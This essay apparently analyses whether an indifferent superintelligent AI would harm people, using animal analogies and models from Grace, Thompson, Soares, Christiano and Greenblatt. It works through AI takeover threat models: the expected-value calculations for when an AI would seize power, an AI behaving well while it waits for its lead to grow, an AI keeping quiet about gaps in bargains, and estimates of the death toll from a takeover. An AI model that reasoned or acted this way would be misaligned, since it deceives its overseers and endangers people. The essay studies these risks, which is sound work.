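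These weaknesses may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises another METR study, which estimates that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. This is probably mostly because AI is helping with the research, even though there are things it can't yet do alone. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

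The new mathematics also bears on the threshold objection. In early November an AI system found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. Human experts have since gone through the proof and understood it, according to *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (Aaronson, November 2026). So far, then, people can still follow the proofs AI finds, even those they had not managed to find themselves, whereas a tadpole or chimpanzee cannot follow a human proof. But people might still fall hopelessly behind if AI produced such proofs faster than anyone could read them.

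### How wide a gap the danger requires

An AI does not have to be more intelligent than people to be indifferent to them, since even a thermostat is indifferent to them. Conquest does not require a wide gap in intelligence either. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men who were no cleverer than the Incas. The Spaniards had horses and steel, and they arrived after an epidemic and a civil war. An AI would need advantages of its own, and it might get them from numbers. Suppose an AI is only as good as a competent engineer but thinks ten times as fast. A million copies working around the clock would do as much as 42 million engineers working 40 hours a week.

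Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* considers an AI that is only modestly better than people at almost all economically important tasks, and argues that a godlike AI won't arrive overnight. Such an AI could make many human workers unnecessary and would be hard to supervise, because people couldn't read everything it wrote. It might also find security flaws before people could repair them. People would still understand what was happening to them, at least afterwards.

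The tadpole comparison is needed for bolder claims. One is that people's resistance would make no difference at all. Another is that people couldn't usefully bargain with the AI or even tell it what they wanted. Conitzer explores this difficulty in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* Neither claim would be safe to assume if people could still understand the AI's plans and interfere with them.

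The size of the gap also affects whether an indifferent AI would attack. Suppose that seizing power would leave it 100 units better off than cooperating, and that a failed attempt would leave it 200 units worse off, because its developers would shut it down. With a 60% chance of success, the expected gain from an attempt is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, so the AI cooperates. With a 99% chance, the expected gain is 97. The AI attacks once its chance of success exceeds two thirds, even though its indifference to people hasn't changed. An AI with a modest lead might therefore behave well for years while it waited for the lead to grow. People could use that time to investigate its goals, provided they didn't assume that its good behaviour already revealed them.

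## Ants and whether the weaker side can talk, trade or give instructions

Skeptics often answer the hope that a superintelligence would bargain with humanity by saying that "we don't trade with ants". They assume that ants have nothing we want, and that we could take it if they did. Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could in fact do a lot of work worth paying for, and that we don't hire them because we can't communicate with them.

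### What ants could sell

Grace lists 19 things ants could do for us. They could clean crevices, the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, check whether a house's foundations are rotting, or carry glue into a crack. They could also stay out of our kitchens, which would save us the trouble of killing them. People can take hardly any of this by force, because the value is in work the ants haven't done yet. Attacking an anthill yields only some soil and a few crumbs.

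Grace estimates a price for one of these jobs, cleaning the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs about 2 kilograms of food a day. That much sugar costs around $3, and she raises the wage to $5 because foraging ants usually collect more than they eat. She bases the amount they could clean on meat ants stripping a carcass. If they need three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small Australian marsupial, they move about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the cafeteria floor weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so the colony could clean it for about $5 a day. A human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour, so $5 buys less than nine minutes of work.

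The ants' wage may even be too high. Seventy grams of meat feeds only 35,000 ants at 2 milligrams per ant, and a colony of that size would eat about 10 cents' worth of sugar a day. But the ants would compete with robot vacuums as well as the human cleaner. A $300 vacuum that lasts three years costs about 27 cents a day and, unlike ants, doesn't walk over the food. Ants would have better prospects inside pipes, where machines cost more. People would face similar competition if an AI could build machines instead of hiring them.

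Grace suggests that, besides language, ants may lack the concepts needed to communicate with us, and that an ant may not have the memory or lasting identity to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. But a simple bargain needs little of this. If we could tell a colony that it would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain.

People get some work out of ants without bargaining with them. Grace notes that farmers have used ants against pests since about 400 AD. Chinese citrus growers hung weaver ants' nests in their trees and laid bamboo strips between the branches so that the ants could patrol the whole orchard. In 2022 Baptiste Piqueret and colleagues reported that ants learned within a few trials to seek out the smell of cancer cells after the researchers had paired it with sugar water. We would surely do more business with ants that understood an offer,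 but a cleverer being can sometimes get useful work just by arranging the weaker one's surroundings. An AI that understood people well might do the same to them instead of paying what their work was worth.

### What people could sell

Grace concludes that the main reason we don't trade with ants won't apply to AI and people, because AI can talk to us. She considers the objection that a superintelligence's concepts would be too far above ours for any conversation. She answers that even "go over there and we won't kill you" would be worth a lot to ants, and it requires no difficult ideas. That offer is also a threat, and ants that accept it lose their home.

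Grace also concludes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. Ants can do many things that we can't, but AI may eventually be able to do everything people can. She wonders whether AI will want to trade with ants for longer than with people, since it could probably work out how to talk to ants. She adds that AI may become very powerful before it can do everything people do, so people may keep some niche uses for a while.

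*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes some of these niches. People can decide what AI agents should aim for and check their work, since unchecked work can create legal liability. Both jobs draw on people's experience of living in the physical world, an advantage the paper describes as strictly provisional. Both also serve the people and companies that use the agents. An AI that did not care about people would not want a human to choose its goals, and liability would matter to it only while courts could still punish it.

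One could also object that a creature nobody can talk to is useless, so ants still show how people treat the powerless and useless. Grace partly accepts this, but replies that even an unskilled creature has some value if it can understand a request to move. That is true, but the value is limited to what it would cost to remove the creature. If poisoning a nest costs $20, a householder who doesn't care about ants won't pay them more than $20 to leave. Similarly, an indifferent AI wouldn't pay people more to move than it would cost to remove them, and that cost would probably fall as the AI became more capable.

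### Comparative advantage

Economists have a more general reason to expect trade, dating to David Ricardo in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trading even if one is better at everything, because each job takes time that could have gone to something else.

Suppose an AI and a person each work ten hours a day, collecting energy or repairing equipment. The figures are invented.

| | AI | Person |
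|---|---|---|
| Energy collected in an hour | 100 units | 1 unit |
| Repairs done in an hour | 10 | 2 |
| Energy given up for each repair | 10 units | 0.5 units |

The AI needs 20 repairs a day. If it does them itself, they take two hours, and it collects 800 units of energy in the other eight. If it hires the person at 4 units a repair, it collects 1,000 units, pays 80 and keeps 920. The person earns 80 units, instead of the 10 they could collect alone. The AI is five times as fast as the person at repairs but a hundred times as fast at collecting energy, so it gains by leaving the repairs to the person. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in repairs.

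The forum post *why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo's argument compares trade with self-sufficiency. The argument assumes that both parties own themselves and can turn down a bad deal. Suppose the person lives on land where the AI could collect another 500 units a day. If the AI takes the land and does its own repairs, it ends up with 1,300 units, 380 more than it gets by trading. In the decision rule, *g* is then 380, and an indifferent AI takes the land.

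Yudkowsky had written that Ricardo's law doesn't keep horses out of glue factories once cars arrive. He had also denied that it shows Europeans could enrich themselves by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land. The post points out in reply that Europeans did stand to gain from such trade, but could gain even more by taking the land, and that a conqueror sometimes takes both the land and the labour.

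Even if the AI leaves the land alone, people may not be able to live on what it pays. Suppose it builds machines that do a repair for 0.2 units of energy. It will then pay a person no more than that per repair, or 4 units for a full day's work. Someone who needs 6 units a day for food and heating would do better to collect 10 units alone, if they still have somewhere to collect them. A commenter on *why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that human help could have negative value, because the AI would have to monitor and test the work. He compares hiring people to letting a toddler make dinner with $77 worth of your ingredients.

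Another forum post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, concludes that people who already have some protection can expect an AI to trade with them, but that trade gives them no extra security. It also argues that trade between nations is a poor guide to trade with an AI, because hardly any nation is better than another at everything, and because most of what an invader could gain is infrastructure it would have to rebuild and people it would have to win over, which takes time and effort.

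### Thompson's patient autocrat

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) argues that an AI strong enough to take everything might still choose not to. In his model, people own zinc, and an AI wants as much of it as it can get to make paperclips. The AI gives people's welfare no weight, so it is indifferent by this report's definition.

Thompson considers three cases, each leaving people in a weaker position. In the first, governments can still punish the AI. If they would lose less by punishing a theft than by allowing it, the AI expects punishment and buys its zinc. In the second, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move to a rival's territory, so a patient AI takes only part of their zinc to keep them from leaving. In the third, the AI has no rivals and people cannot escape. It can take everything at once, which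 leaves people with little reason to produce more, or it can take a share every year. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure autocrat taxes his subjects instead of looting them because he profits from their future work.

Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, *s* what it can take in each later year from people it has ruined, and *T* the yearly tax. The AI values next year's income at *δ* times this year's, where *δ* is between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient AI. Taxing is worth *T* / (1 − *δ*) in total, and taking everything is worth *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*). The AI therefore taxes when

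*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, all invented values, the AI taxes when *δ* is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to tax, because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. He warns that developers who build short-sighted AIs to make them safer might make them more predatory.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough zinc for themselves, so that there is little to steal. If the AI wants more and is willing to wait for it, it has to pay in advance. This works only if people act together and the AI can't force them to work. Thompson doesn't test the second condition, because his model allows the AI only to steal, trade or ignore people in this case.

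Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape, and the AI is short-sighted. This conclusion assumes that people's work remains worth taxing. He defends that assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage, arguing that the AI could spend its time on interstellar engineering while people made the zinc. But his model doesn't include the option of replacing people with machines. Suppose the AI could do so at a one-off cost of 150, and the machines produced 60 a year from the second year on. The AI would also seize the 100 that people had, leaving it down 50 in the first year. The table gives the total value of each choice.

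| Patience (*δ*) | Take everything | Tax people | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **110** | 80 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 140 | **200** | 190 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 | **490** |

The short-sighted AI loots people, the fairly patient one taxes them, and the very patient one replaces them with machines. Patience protects people in Thompson's version, but here too much of it endangers them, because a very patient AI has time to recover the cost of the machines. If the machines produced less than the 40 a year that people pay in tax, the AI would never gain by replacing people. So whether the AI spares people depends on how useful they are compared with machines, which was Grace's worry.

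Thompson also thinks his patient AI might enslave people. It would feed and educate its slaves and give them medical care if that made them more productive, and it would have no reason to be gratuitously cruel. The harm would come from the AI's use of people, whereas a malicious AI would give up some zinc to hurt them.

Thompson calls an AI "indifferent" only if it is self-sufficient and doesn't want anything people own. Such an AI would have little reason to steal from people, but it might harm them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop if the terms were easy enough to define and enforce, and that the worse the damage, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay. But they would also need something that a self-sufficient AI wanted. The ants in Hawking's valley couldn't have bribed the dam builder, however much they stood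 to lose, because they had nothing to offer.

### What ants would ask humans to do

A superintelligence that wanted to obey people would raise another difficulty, because people would have to tell it what to do. Conitzer explores this in his fictional memoirs of humans who serve ants. He assumes that the humans do what the ants ask, and looks at how well the ants fare.

In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on farms that cover much of the land. They drop each anteater next to a colony and spear it, but sometimes it eats a lot of ants first. The ants could not have ruled this out in advance, because they can't understand what an anteater farm is. By contrast, in the usual story about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, the designers can at least see their mistake afterwards. Conitzer's humans are sorry when ants die, but their wish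 to kill anteaters is stronger, so they are neither malicious nor indifferent towards the ants.

Several of the other memoirs are about a fungus that wipes out colonies, and in each the humans face a different limit on what they may do. In one, they can study the world in their spare time but must keep doing the same tasks for the ants, such as building bridges. They identify the fungus, but the colonies still collapse. In another, they can only give the ants information. They can explain where food and predators are, but not what an infection is. Conitzer compares this to proposals for an AI that only answers questions. In a third, the humans can act only in ways that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but aren't allowed to develop an antifungal, and many colonies die. These limits make anteater farms less likely, but they also prevent the humans from giving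 the help the ants most need.

The final memoir removes the limits and asks the humans to do whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has given up talking to the ants and tries to interpret their behaviour. After some controversy, it has decided that the ants would probably like some of them to travel near the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts there is a right answer, since an ant that could understand the question would be a different kind of creature. If the council maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

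This is a problem for Russell's proposal that machines should be uncertain about what people want and let people stop them. In the earlier example of a machine with a doubtful plan, going ahead was worth 2 and letting the owner decide was worth 8, because the owner knew whether the plan was good. If the owner had no idea and approved half of such plans at random, asking would be worth only 1, so a machine that was still trying to help would do better to go ahead without asking.

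Conitzer doesn't think this makes current alignment research worthless. He suggests that many researchers may have in mind a more modest AI, one less far above us than we are above ants, and describes five possibilities.

| Kind of AI | What it would be like | What Conitzer thinks of it |
|---|---|---|
| Not much smarter than people | A talented person could almost match it on one subject after a lifetime of study | People could still help make decisions, but he sees little reason to expect AI to stop there |
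| Far ahead in some abilities | It might suddenly release a deadly organism even if it couldn't develop new scientific theories | More realistic, and possible before superintelligence |
| A shallow imitator of people | It would make odd mistakes but be fast and effective | It could overpower people or gradually damage society |
| Able to build a stronger AI | It would not be superintelligent itself | It might help with alignment, but would probably be as much in the dark as we are |
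| Brilliant but without access to human experience | It would resemble an expert on colour who has never seen red | People might be able to supply some of what it lacks |

Conitzer argues against the "not much smarter" possibility on the grounds that humans appeared only recently and that quantum physics may be close to the limit of what we can comprehend. After a century, physicists still have no good intuitive understanding of it. But engineers use quantum theory to design lasers and computer chips, so people can give useful instructions about something they find baffling.

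### Bargains and instructions

Conitzer's argument doesn't refute Grace's, because a bargain requires fewer shared ideas than a full set of instructions. Ants that understood the offer of honey could check whether the honey was there without knowing what a kitchen is for. But they would never think of asking for an antifungal. Talking helps the weaker side only with things it can think of, unless the stronger side wants to help with the rest.

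A bargain can also fail to cover the real danger. A dam builder could promise never to step on an anthill, keep that promise and still drown the ants by flooding the valley. If people made a deal with a superintelligence about land and electricity, it might still ruin them in a way nobody had thought to include. An AI that cared about people would have a reason to warn them about such gaps, as far as it could explain them. An indifferent AI would keep quiet if a warning hindered its goal at all, and would exploit the gaps if that helped.

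People can still follow the proofs that AI finds, so they are not yet in the ants' position. People could probably make the simple deals Grace has in mind with most of the AIs in Conitzer's table, and understand much of what they were agreeing to. If the gap between people and AI kept growing, people's work would become less valuable to the AI, and they would find it harder to know what to ask for in return.

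## Plankton and bees, and whether an indifferent AI would leave people alone

People would not need to bargain with a superintelligence that had no interest in them or in anything they used. Humans pay no attention to most species on Earth, and many of those species live much as they did before humans existed. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez's entry in the funder Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI essay contest, argues that a misaligned AI would most likely ignore people in the same way, or else cooperate with them or avoid them.

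### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Brennan-Marquez's main example of cooperation is bees. Humans could probably wipe them out, but bees pollinate crops, so farmers have a selfish reason to keep them alive. His example of avoidance is jellyfish, because it is easier for a swimmer to swim away from one than to fight it. Plankton are his example of inattention. He imagines a "Bee Intelligentsia" in 10,000 BC that writes papers about the danger from humans. He says these bees would be right about the danger but wrong to give it so much weight.

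He uses the word "indifference" only for the plankton. But a farmer can protect bees, and a swimmer can avoid jellyfish, without giving either animal's welfare any weight. Under the decision rule, animals with a weight *w* of zero are safe only while *g*, the net gain from harming them, is zero or less. Farmers who killed bees would lose part of their harvest, killing jellyfish takes more trouble than avoiding them, and killing plankton would help hardly anyone's plans. If one of these facts changed, people indifferent to that animal would start killing it.

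Animals can decline even when they are useful to people. Bumblebees pollinate crops, as honeybees do, but no beekeeper loses money when a wild colony dies. The number of honeybee hives that people keep grew by about 45% in the half-century to the late 2000s, while the rusty patched bumblebee of North America declined by about 87% in the twenty years before the US government listed it as endangered in 2017.

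### From counting species to a probability

Brennan-Marquez argues that catastrophes make up a small, perhaps negligible, share of relations between species, and that we have no reason to expect AI to be different. He notes that the ocean species we avoid or ignore far outnumber all the mammals humans have ever met.

The share of species that humans wipe out depends on which species one counts. Suppose a region has 10,000 species, of which 9,900 live out at sea and 100 where people are about to build a city. If the city wipes out 80 of those 100, humans have destroyed 0.8% of the region's species but 80% of those on the building site. People live where companies build data centres and power stations, so they might be more like the species on the site. To choose between the two figures, we would have to know whether an AI would want the places where people live, which is what the count was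 supposed to help us predict.

A count of today's species also leaves out those that have already disappeared. North America lost about 70% of its genera of large mammals, including mammoths, around the time people spread across the continent. Researchers still disagree about how much of this loss was caused by hunting and how much by a changing climate.

Being left alone so far also doesn't guarantee much about the future. If an AI had a 1% chance each year of starting a project that destroyed people's habitat, the chance of avoiding this for 300 years would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

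### Whether more capability changes the odds

Brennan-Marquez expects the objection that an AI would be far more capable than any animal. He replies that greater capability makes it easier to destroy people but also easier to avoid them or work with them. If people invented a way to kill whole schools of jellyfish with electromagnetic energy, the same invention might let a diver deal with a single jellyfish, and nobody would bother killing the rest. He concludes that capability by itself is no reason to expect a larger share of catastrophes.

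Suppose an AI would need 100 units of effort to eliminate people and 40 to avoid them. If greater capability cuts both to a tenth, avoiding people still takes less effort, at 4 units against 10. But if elimination falls to 1 unit and avoidance only to 4, eliminating them takes less. Brennan-Marquez is right that we can't tell from capability alone which will happen. We therefore don't know which way the odds will move, but we can't conclude that they will stay the same.

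There is some reason to think an indifferent AI would harm people. An AI that left people alone would have to leave them the land, water and sunlight they need, and these resources are worth more to an agent that can do more with them. People in 1800, for example, lost nothing by leaving uranium in the ground, because they did not know how to get energy from it.

Whaling shows both effects. From the 1860s kerosene replaced whale oil in many lamps, which gave people less reason to kill whales. But steamships and explosive harpoons let whalers catch blue and fin whales, which had been too fast for sailing crews. Whalers killed almost three million whales in the twentieth century, and people found new uses for the oil, including margarine. For most of that century, advances in hunting affected whales more than substitutes for whale products did.

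Brennan-Marquez accepts that much depends on what the AI wants. He says an AI that wanted to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere might doom civilisation, but one that wanted to make art or "exhaustively master the game of Go" might have no effect on it. Exhaustively mastering Go is a poor example of a harmless goal. The full-sized board has more than 10^170 legal positions, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so an AI with that goal could always use another computer. An AI that was satisfied with beating every other player would be much safer. Whether an AI would ever stop wanting more resources matters more than whether its goal sounds peaceful.

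### Soares's two reasons

Yudkowsky remarked that an AI could use people's atoms for something else. Taken literally, this is a poor reason for an AI to kill people, because all human bodies together weigh about 400 million tonnes, roughly one part in 15 trillion of the Earth's mass. The remark is more convincing if "atoms" stands for everything that people depend on.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, starts from this remark in *But why would the AI kill us* and gives two reasons why an AI that was completely indifferent to people would kill them. One is resources. He recalls that burning everything living on a square metre releases about ten times as much energy as sunlight delivers there in a day, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years.

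It holds up reasonably well on land. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly in land plants, and burning them all would release about 2 × 10^22 joules. The land receives that much energy from sunlight in nine or ten days, and the Sun gives it off in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The forests would be useful fuel for an AI just starting out, but almost nothing to one that had surrounded the Sun with solar panels. Even then, an indifferent AI would burn them if there were any net gain.

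Soares's argument about resources covers two kinds of harm. An AI could harm people by using them or their crops as fuel. It could also take the Sun's light and freeze the Earth, killing people as a side effect, since it would collect just as much energy if the Earth were empty. In his interview on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares mentions only the side effect.

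The other reason an AI might remove people is to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Soares thinks an AI would find it easier to take people apart than to watch them closely enough to stop every attempt. Carl Shulman replied in the discussion that assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would take little energy, even compared with the energy needed to keep that person alive. If so, an AI with a secure hold on power would gain little from removing people, but one that had only just seized power might not yet have the guards.

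Indifference explains why the AI would have no objection to people's deaths, but not why it would carry out a killing of this kind. Its reason would be what people could do with their engineers and computer chips. Plankton have never given anyone such a reason. People can defend themselves, which makes them safer than plankton in one way but also makes an AI less likely to ignore them.

### What it would cost to leave the Earth its sunlight

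People who want faster AI development often argue that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would not need the Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He starts with the share of the Sun's light that the Earth receives.

The Sun shines equally in all directions, so at the Earth's distance *d* its light is spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc of this light with an area of π*r*². Its share is therefore

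π*r*² / 4π*d*² = *r*² / 4*d*²

With *r* at 6.4 million metres and *d* at 150 billion metres, the share is about 4.5 parts in ten billion, or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would lose that share of its energy if it left a gap for the Earth.

Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, for $77. The proportion is the same, and although Arnault wouldn't miss $77, that alone won't make him send it to you. In the decision rule, *g* is tiny but positive, and if the AI gives people no weight, *w* × *L* is zero, so any positive gain is enough for it to take the light.

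Commenters pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who says only that rich people don't spend money on goals they don't have. Another commenter objected that Arnault couldn't afford to give $77 to everybody, whereas an AI would have to spare only one Earth. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that people wouldn't be the only candidates, since every earlier generation of AI might want a planet too. Someone else replied that humans already exist, so the AI can't avoid deciding what happens to them. These points matter only if the AI has some generosity to distribute.

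Yudkowsky and Soares take the same position in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, they point out that you could easily keep 41 stones in your house but almost certainly don't. They also argue that preserving humans would require the AI to do more than give up some sunlight. Solar panels closer to the Sun than the Earth is have to orbit faster to stay up, so the AI would struggle to keep a gap lined up with the Earth, and heat from the panels could cook the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. Before it reached the Sun, the AI might want the oceans to cool its computers.

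Keeping people alive wouldn't require the whole Earth, though. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. Crops turn at most about 1% of sunlight into food, so feeding everyone might take 100 times that much sunlight. That is still less than a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AI still wouldn't keep people alive unless it preferred living humans to everything else it could do with 800 gigawatts.

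Any sensible agent compares the possible uses of its power in this way. But for an AI that had the Sun's whole output, another 800 gigawatts would add only about two parts in a million billion. If the AI had already done the things it wanted most, the best remaining use of that power might be worth little to it, and a slight preference for living people could be enough to make it spare them.

### Whether a very small weight would be enough

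Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, made this objection in reply to *But why would the AI kill us*. He guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and he says people willingly spend much more than that on causes they barely care about. If an AI would lose so little by sparing people, their survival depends on whether it cares about them even slightly.

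In the decision rule, let everything the AI could hope to achieve be worth 1, and let *L*, the loss of all human life, also be 1. If *g* is a billionth, the AI spares people when *w*, the weight it gives human survival, exceeds a billionth. A weight of one millionth would be a thousand times that threshold.

Christiano thinks preferences form in a messy way, so there are many ways an AI might come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. He puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at about 50%, not 99%. He thinks complete indifference is a less likely cause of these deaths than any of three others: a war between AIs that each need to grow quickly, a weak AI that kills people to win control, and an AI with some particular preference that people get in the way of. His examples of the last include an AI that wants to turn the Earth into a data centre and one that just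 doesn't like humans much. Of these causes, only dislike could count as malice, and only if the AI wanted people to suffer or die as an end in itself.

Soares replied that his essay was about an AI that doesn't care at all, and that whether an AI would care a little is a separate question. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something rather like humans, but he expects it to prefer an improved imitation to the people who already exist. He points out that humans who set out to preserve nature might change it deeply, for instance to stop wild animals suffering. His 2023 parable, which the book's supplement reprints in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, ends with an AI filling galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human figures dance.

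This is a serious difficulty for Christiano, because a positive weight on something that resembles people won't save people. The difficulty isn't decisive, since humans sometimes respect what other creatures want instead of redesigning them. In the decision rule, *w* has to be a weight on the welfare of existing people. A fondness for human-shaped puppets would belong in the AI's own goal.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, raises another objection, that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of one's resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

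The objection is strongest for an AI that values every galaxy equally. If it could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be a whole galaxy, and it would spare people only if it preferred them to a galaxy full of whatever else it wanted. If instead each doubling of its resources is worth the same to the AI, then by giving up a billionth of them it loses about 1.4 billionths of the value of a doubling, whether it has a thousand galaxies or a billion. A very small preference for people could outweigh that loss.

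Greenblatt answers that by slight caring he means being willing to spend a billionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He adds that even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. That shows such minds are possible, though humans are his only example.

### Estimates of how many people would die

In the Redwood Research post *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have seized practically all power and asks how many people would die. He calls the subject very speculative, but estimates that about half of all people would die on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. The table lists his figures for each cause and adds the kind of harm.

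| Cause | Kind of harm | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid industrial growth | Mainly side effect | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The takeover itself | Mainly removal | About 25% of people on average, if growth hasn't caused extinction | 5% |
| A wish to kill people or change them drastically | Malice, or a distorted interest in people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

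The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The overall expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

For industrial growth, he puts the chance that AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at 85%, and the chance that such a motive isn't enough at 20%. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68%, so he begins with roughly a 70% chance that AIs have a slight motive and that it is enough. The motive could fail to protect people if the AI were impatient or racing against other AIs. The AI might also never get round to acting on it, as people often don't with things they care about only a little.

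An AI could have a reason to keep people alive without caring about them. Greenblatt includes the possibility that other civilisations, such as aliens the AI might meet later, would reward it for sparing humans. Such a reward would make *g* negative, so even an AI with a *w* of zero would spare people. In the later discussion, he put the chance that an AI would care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on people at only about 35%. He relied more on outside rewards, so his optimism depends heavily on bargains with beings that nobody has detected. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%.

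John Clark Levin (2026) thinks Greenblatt's estimate of deaths is too low because people would resist desperately if an AI's factories were about to boil the oceans. The AI would then have a reason to exterminate them deliberately, rather than kill them as a side effect. Levin thinks an AI is unlikely to care enough about people to disarm them gently but too little to mind killing billions of them with its factories. He also thinks it unlikely that about half of humanity would die. He compares this to airliner accidents, in which usually nobody dies, but when anyone does, everyone does about half the time. If AI takes over, he expects about 89% of people to die on average.

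His point about resistance is strong if people can see the danger coming while they still have armies and power stations, but weaker if the AI has already taken these away. Greenblatt notes that human coups often kill surprisingly few people, because bloodshed can provoke more resistance than it prevents. Commenters replied that coup leaders usually want subjects to rule, and an AI might not.

### Scale, speed and cost

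Whether an indifferent AI would leave people alone depends first on the scale of its goals. If it needs only a few data centres, it may gain nothing by harming people. If its goals require as much energy and matter as it can get, sparing people always sets those goals back somewhat, and how much depends largely on whether it is in a hurry.

Greenblatt expects that moving people into shelters would delay an AI by less than a year, and probably less than a month. A patient AI without rivals would lose only about a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, even if the delay lasted a year. But if two equally strong AIs are competing and each doubles its factories every month, one that pauses for a month to build shelters ends up half the size of its rival. If they then divide everything in proportion to their size, the one that paused gets a third instead of a half, so it loses a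 sixth of everything by sparing people.

Sparing people could also reduce what an AI expects to gain if it were struggling with them for control. If killing them raised its chance of keeping power from 90% to 95%, then by sparing them it would lose, on average, 5% of everything it could gain. The table shows how large *w* has to be in each case, again counting everything the AI could gain as 1 and the loss of all human life as 1.

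| The AI's position | What it gains by not sparing people (*g*) | Weight needed to spare them |
|---|---|---|
| Modest goal, no threat from people | Zero or less | None |
| Vast goal, patient and without rivals | About a billionth | More than a billionth |
| Vast goal, still afraid of people | 0.05 | More than 0.05 |
| Vast goal, racing an equal rival | About 0.17 | More than 0.17 |

Whether *w* is exactly zero or just slightly above it matters much only in the second row. Christiano has good reason to doubt that training would leave an AI with a weight of exactly zero, but in the last two rows, a weight of one in a thousand would save nobody. An AI might also have to get through a struggle with people or a race with other AIs before it could safely be patient. Developers relying on a little kindness would therefore also have to prevent such struggles and races, or make the AI care about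 people much more.

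## Livestock, pets and infants as examples of use and care

People rarely think about gophers or plankton, but they look after horses, hens and babies every day. Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, predicted that machines would one day look after people in much the same way. A Christchurch newspaper printed his prediction in June 1863, in a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*.

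### Butler's tame humans

Butler thought people were building their own successors and would become to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected this to be fairly comfortable. People mostly treat their animals kindly, he argued, and machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, mend them and build the next generation.

Butler's machines would spare people even if they were indifferent to them, because killing people would leave the machines without stokers and mechanics.

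Butler saw that this protection might not last. Machines would depend on people only until they could reproduce by themselves, and he thought people had every reason to help them do it. He ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, though it is hard to tell how serious he was.

AI still needs people to run chip factories, mines and power stations, so Butler's reason holds for now. But the United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries took over their work. There are roughly 7 million horses today, still far fewer than in 1915, and people keep them mostly because they enjoy riding rather than for work.

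Being useful also protects only as many individuals as the stronger party needs. Males of laying breeds lay no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so hatcheries around the world kill about seven billion male chicks a year, most within a day of hatching. An AI that needed 50 million people to run its mines, factories and power stations would have a reason to keep about 0.6% of humanity alive.

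### Ask a chicken

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told Time (2023) that AI would become smarter than people and take over, and "if you want to know what that feels like, ask a chicken". He repeated the remark in June 2025 on the podcast The Diary of a CEO (episode *Godfather of AI*), describing life "when you're not the apex intelligence".

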